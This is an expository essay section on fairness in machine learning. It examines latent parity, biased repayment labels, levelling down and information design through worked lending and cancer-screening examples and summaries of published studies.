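A college would like to admit students by their potential, but it sees only grades and test scores. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, call the qualities that ought to decide the matter the construct space and the measurements the observed space. Nobody can inspect the construct space, so every fairness method relies on an assumption about it. They describe two:

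- "What you see is what you get": the measurements reflect the true qualities closely.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, so any large difference in the measurements comes from the measuring.

They prove that treating the groups alike as groups guarantees non-discrimination under the second assumption, but the guarantee fails without it. If one group really performs better, equalising decisions discriminates against that group, because its members get worse decisions than less able people in the other group.

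The second assumption can be a policy instead of a belief. A college may accept that applicants from poor neighbourhoods are less well prepared, but refuse to hold the quality of their schools against them. The mathematics is the same either way, but evidence of a real difference in preparation would refute only the belief.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces many disputes about fairness to this choice of assumption. Someone who thinks a given score is harder to reach in one group will want to treat people with equal scores differently depending on their group, and can call that fair to individuals as well as to groups.

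Latent parity requires a broader assumption of equality between the groups than parity in a single decision does. Two groups might be equally likely to repay a loan but not equally likely to need a particular medical test. An owner who matches their distributions over the whole code treats the groups as equal for every later use of the code.

### How biased labels turn a loss into a gain

The lender from the earlier sections has codes that rank applicants within each group. According to its records, 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 repay. Suppose the difference comes entirely from the lender's collectors, who give late payers in group 0 an extra month but immediately record late payers in group 1 as defaulters. With the same extra month, the 30 people in group 1's middle band would have repaid too, so the true repayment rate is 60% in both groups.

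For 100 applicants per group, three rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on true repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the records: approve 60% of group 0, 30% of group 1 | 100% | 85% |
| Use matched codes: approve the top 60% of each group | 85% | 100% |
| Use matched codes: approve the top 30% of each group | 85% | 70% |

Switching from the first rule to the second lowers accuracy by 15 points when measured against the recorded labels, but raises it by 15 points when measured against the true ones. Testing on held-out data would not show this gain, because the held-out labels come from the same collectors.

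However, a consumer who trains on the records can't tell the third rule from the second, since both score 85%. In the middle band, everyone in group 0 is recorded as having repaid and everyone in group 1 as having defaulted. If group 0 is larger, a consumer who maximises accuracy approves the band and decides correctly for everyone. If group 1 is larger, the same consumer refuses the band, and 30 more creditworthy people in group 0 lose their loans while nobody in group 1 gains one. Matching the codes doesn't correct the labels, so the owner would also have to correct them or specify what share of applicants to approve.

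Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, ask which fairness test suits which assumption about the groups and the records. They say a suitable test should rule out any selection gap larger than the groups' true difference, but still allow a perfect predictor of the true outcome to pass. Demographic parity meets these criteria if the groups are truly equal, and equalized odds does if the records are accurate. Their example is reoffending, which courts know about only through arrests, and they cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime.

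They find both assumptions unlikely in practice and propose a compromise, which assumes that a fraction α of the recorded difference is real. If the lender thinks that a third of its 30-point gap is real, it should tolerate selection gaps of up to 10 points. An encoder with Δ ≤ 0.10 would keep every consumer within that limit, whereas exact parity would lower true accuracy by at least 5 points, averaged over the groups. α is hard to choose because the data that would reveal it are themselves in doubt.

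### Consumers whom nobody supervises

Even if the groups are equal and the labels are bad, this shows only that particular decisions should satisfy demographic parity. The argument for matching the codes themselves depends on an assumption made by Madras and colleagues, that the data owner can't rely on the goodwill of the people who use the codes.

This premise has to hold, but only up to a point. An owner who can't stop consumers from adding their own columns can't offer any guarantee. The arrangement suits an owner who can't control what a consumer's model is for but can control what goes into it, perhaps by contract or by running the model on the owner's computers.

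This approach also requires an encoder that actually bounds the parity gaps of downstream predictors. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested encoders on tasks other than the one used in training. On health data, some predictors of weakly related outcomes had larger parity gaps on the supposedly fair codes than an ordinary model had on the raw data. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) had already noted the burden this places on auditors and regulators, who must certify that the data are fair to use. The scheme replaces trust in many data consumers with trust in one owner and its certifier.

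### When the difference is real

Breast cancer affects very few men, as Parikh and colleagues point out, and no one attributes that to flawed records. Suppose a disease affects 20 in 100 women and 2 in 100 men. A screening programme that uses matched codes must recall the same share of each sex. If it recalls 20%, at least 18 of every 100 men are recalled without having the disease. If it recalls 2%, it misses at least 18 of the 20 sick women in every 100.

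Equal recall rates also change how likely a recalled patient is to have the condition. In the edema experiment of Parikh and colleagues, the share of flagged patients who had the condition differed between men and women by 8 percentage points with an ordinary network and by 16 with latent parity. A doctor would have to know the patient's sex to interpret the flag.

Medical records can also mislead. If doctors diagnose one group later, its disease will look more severe on X-rays. Only someone who knows the clinics can tell whether later diagnosis explains a difference between the groups.

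### Can hiding the group improve predictions?

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) address settings such as diagnosis, where fairness means predicting as well as possible for every group. They call a fair encoder effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if the code remains as useful as the features for predicting the outcome. They prove that no encoder can be both when the training and test data follow the same distribution.

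A well-trained ordinary model uses group-related features only if they help to predict the outcome. Features that help in training help equally in a test on the same kind of data, so removing them makes predictions worse. If none of them help, the model already ignores them, so the encoder has nothing to remove.

They tested this with adversarial encoders on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. With ordinary test data, the encoders did not clearly improve accuracy for either group in any of eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They then damaged the training data for one group by blurring half of its positive images, deleting half of its positive cases or relabelling half of them as healthy. The test data was left undamaged. The encoders helped that group only when the damage was blurring, and only where the group was easy to recognise from the image.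 Where it was hard to recognise, the encoders made predictions substantially worse for both groups.

Of these tests, the relabelling experiment is the closest to the collectors' records, and the encoders brought little benefit in it. This is evidence against the biased-label argument, but it isn't decisive. The argument requires the groups' true disease rates to be equal, and the experiment didn't make them equal. Adversarial encoders also often leave information about group membership in the code.

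A better reply to the theorem is that it assumes the encoder uses only the features, while an encoder with one bijection per group also uses A. In the test-score example, suppose that coaching added the extra 2 points to every score in group 1, and that people repay exactly when their score without coaching is above 0. With equally large groups, no predictor that uses only the scores can be right more than about 86% of the time. If the encoder subtracts 2 from group 1's scores, it removes the group information, and a cutoff at 0 is then always right for the same population and labels.

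But a predictor given both the score and the group would do just as well. The gain comes from knowing the group, which the owner used and the consumer could have too. A defender of latent parity still has to explain why the consumer shouldn't know the group.

### Equality by making someone worse off

Suppose a test finds 90% of cancers in group 0 and 70% in group 1. A developer can equalise the rates by finding more cancers in group 1 or by missing more in group 0. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods do the latter, which is called levelling down, because the methods measure only the gap between groups. They are concerned about harming the better-off group when this isn't needed to help the other.

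Their most direct objection is that levelling down harms patients without benefiting anyone. They also argue that it shows unequal concern for people, can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and wastes a chance to fix the underlying inequality. They add that few theories of justice support it, because in most of them how well off people are matters as well as the gaps between them. They don't rule out every justification, but they find that developers rarely measure what would be needed to establish one.

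Latent parity is open to this objection because an encoder that gives everybody the same code achieves Δ = 0, and the requirement does not measure how many people this hurts.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum rate for every group. If the minimum were 85%, the developer could leave group 0 at 90% but would have to find more cancers in group 1, which would probably cause more false alarms.

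The best reply is that when goods are scarce, one group's loss can help the other. If a university has 1,000 places, admitting fewer people from one group lets it admit more from the other. A floor also has to apply to a known decision-maker, and a floor on detection rates needs outcomes that people trust. An owner who releases codes to strangers has no such decision to regulate. The scarcity argument is much weaker in medicine, where missing one patient's cancer doesn't help another patient.

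### Choosing what a decision-maker may see

Economists treat choosing an encoder as choosing what information a decision-maker receives. In 1997, administrators at Berkeley gave the law school's admissions committee applicants' test scores only in broad intervals, to influence whom it admitted. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) recount this case in *Algorithm Design*. They study a setting in which a designer who cares about fairness controls the inputs, and a user who cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. They define fairness as a small difference between the two groups' error rates.

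Their fairness-accuracy frontier contains the outcomes for which no alternative improves both groups' error rates and the gap between them at once. Its shape depends on the inputs. Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other group, which can happen when the data describe one group more precisely. Otherwise they are group-balanced. Liang and colleagues conclude in the 2026 journal version that a designer can justify making predictions worse for both groups to narrow the gap if and only if the inputs are group-skewed.

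One of their examples shows when withholding an input helps. Half of each group has the positive outcome. A signal predicts the outcome perfectly in group r but is right only 60% of the time in group b.

| What the user receives | Error, group r | Error, group b |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | 0% | 40% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The signal, reversed at random for 40% of group r | 40% | 40% |

A designer who cares mostly about the gap and can't treat the groups differently withholds the signal, although that hurts everyone. If the designer is allowed to use group membership to add the noise, the option in the last row has no gap and is better for both groups than withholding the signal. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a designer who can use group membership when preparing the data should never completely withhold a useful input. If the designer can't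 use group membership, banning the input can be the best option. They suggest that the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions may therefore give some universities a reason to drop test scores.

The last row is still levelling down, since group r goes from no errors to 40% and group b gains nothing.

The user can always ignore the data, so the designer cannot make the user accept a result that is worse for them than deciding without it. Within that limit, the designer can usually get the outcome it wants by reducing the data to a recommendation that is in the user's interest to follow.

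These results support preparing data separately for each group, as bijective encoders do, but they don't favor latent parity in particular. The designer in the model knows the decision and the user's aims. An owner who knows both can choose a more suitable code than one that guards against every possible rule.

### Who pays in a loan market

Suppose now that the lender's records are accurate, and that it earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 50 on each default. With 100 applicants per group, its options are:

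| Approved | Repaid | Defaulted | Creditworthy applicants refused | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of group 0, 30% of group 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 30% of each | 60 | 0 | 30 | 600 |
| 45% of each | 75 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 60% of each | 90 | 30 | 0 | −600 |

As before, the refused creditworthy applicants are all in group 0 and the defaulters all in group 1.

A lender that sees only matched codes will choose the second row, because it needs a repayment rate of 5/6 to break even and the middle band's rate is only 1/2. This satisfies demographic parity, but 30 people in group 0 lose loans that they would have repaid, the lender loses a third of its profit, and group 1 gets the same number of loans as before.

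The result depends on the groups' sizes. If group 1 makes up less than 1/6 of applicants, more than 5/6 of the middle band repays, and the lender approves the whole band. The lender and the group 1 borrowers who default then bear the cost instead. Yeom and Tschantz note that a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it, so higher approval rates don't necessarily benefit group 1. The new defaults would also become part of the next model's training data.

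The owner can also change who bears the cost by releasing less information. Suppose the groups are equally large and the code shows only whether an applicant is in the top 40% of their group. Of the 80 people in that category, 70 would repay. Lending to them earns 200, more than refusing everyone, so the lender approves them all. Compared with the second row, ten more people in group 0 get loans they will repay, ten more in group 1 get loans they won't repay, and the lender earns 400 less. The code now acts as a recommendation of the kind Liang and colleagues describe, and whoever sets the 40% cutoff decides who bears the cost.

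If the collectors' bias explains the records, the ten people in group 1 would repay as well, given the extra month, and the lender would earn 800 instead of 200.

### What the alternatives need

Each alternative to latent parity asks for different knowledge and puts its trust in different people:

| Approach | What someone must know | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Latent parity with one bijection per group | The group of everyone encoded | The data owner, and consumers to use only the codes |
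| Class-conditional matching with one bijection per group | The same, plus outcomes for training | The same, plus whoever recorded the outcomes |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Each applicant's group; outcomes if the aim is equal error rates | The decision-maker |
| A fairness constraint on one model | Groups during training; outcomes if the aim is equal error rates | That model's developer |

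Separate thresholds are the simplest to explain and adjust, but the decision-maker must openly use each person's group membership, which the law may forbid. Constraining a single model can avoid using group membership at decision time, but the constraint doesn't apply to models that other teams build. Minimum rates can be enforced either way.

Class-conditional matching allows for real differences between the groups and still constrains every consumer, but it depends most heavily on the labels. If the labels came from the collectors' records, it would place group 1's late payers among the defaulters, and a consumer who approved only the repayers' codes would refuse all of these late payers. An audit based on the same records would find a true-positive rate of 100% in both groups, even though half of group 1's creditworthy applicants were refused loans.

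A lender can test for that bias by giving late payers in both groups the same extra month and counting how many in each group repay. But this test can't settle whether a real difference that began with unequal schools or wages should count against an applicant.
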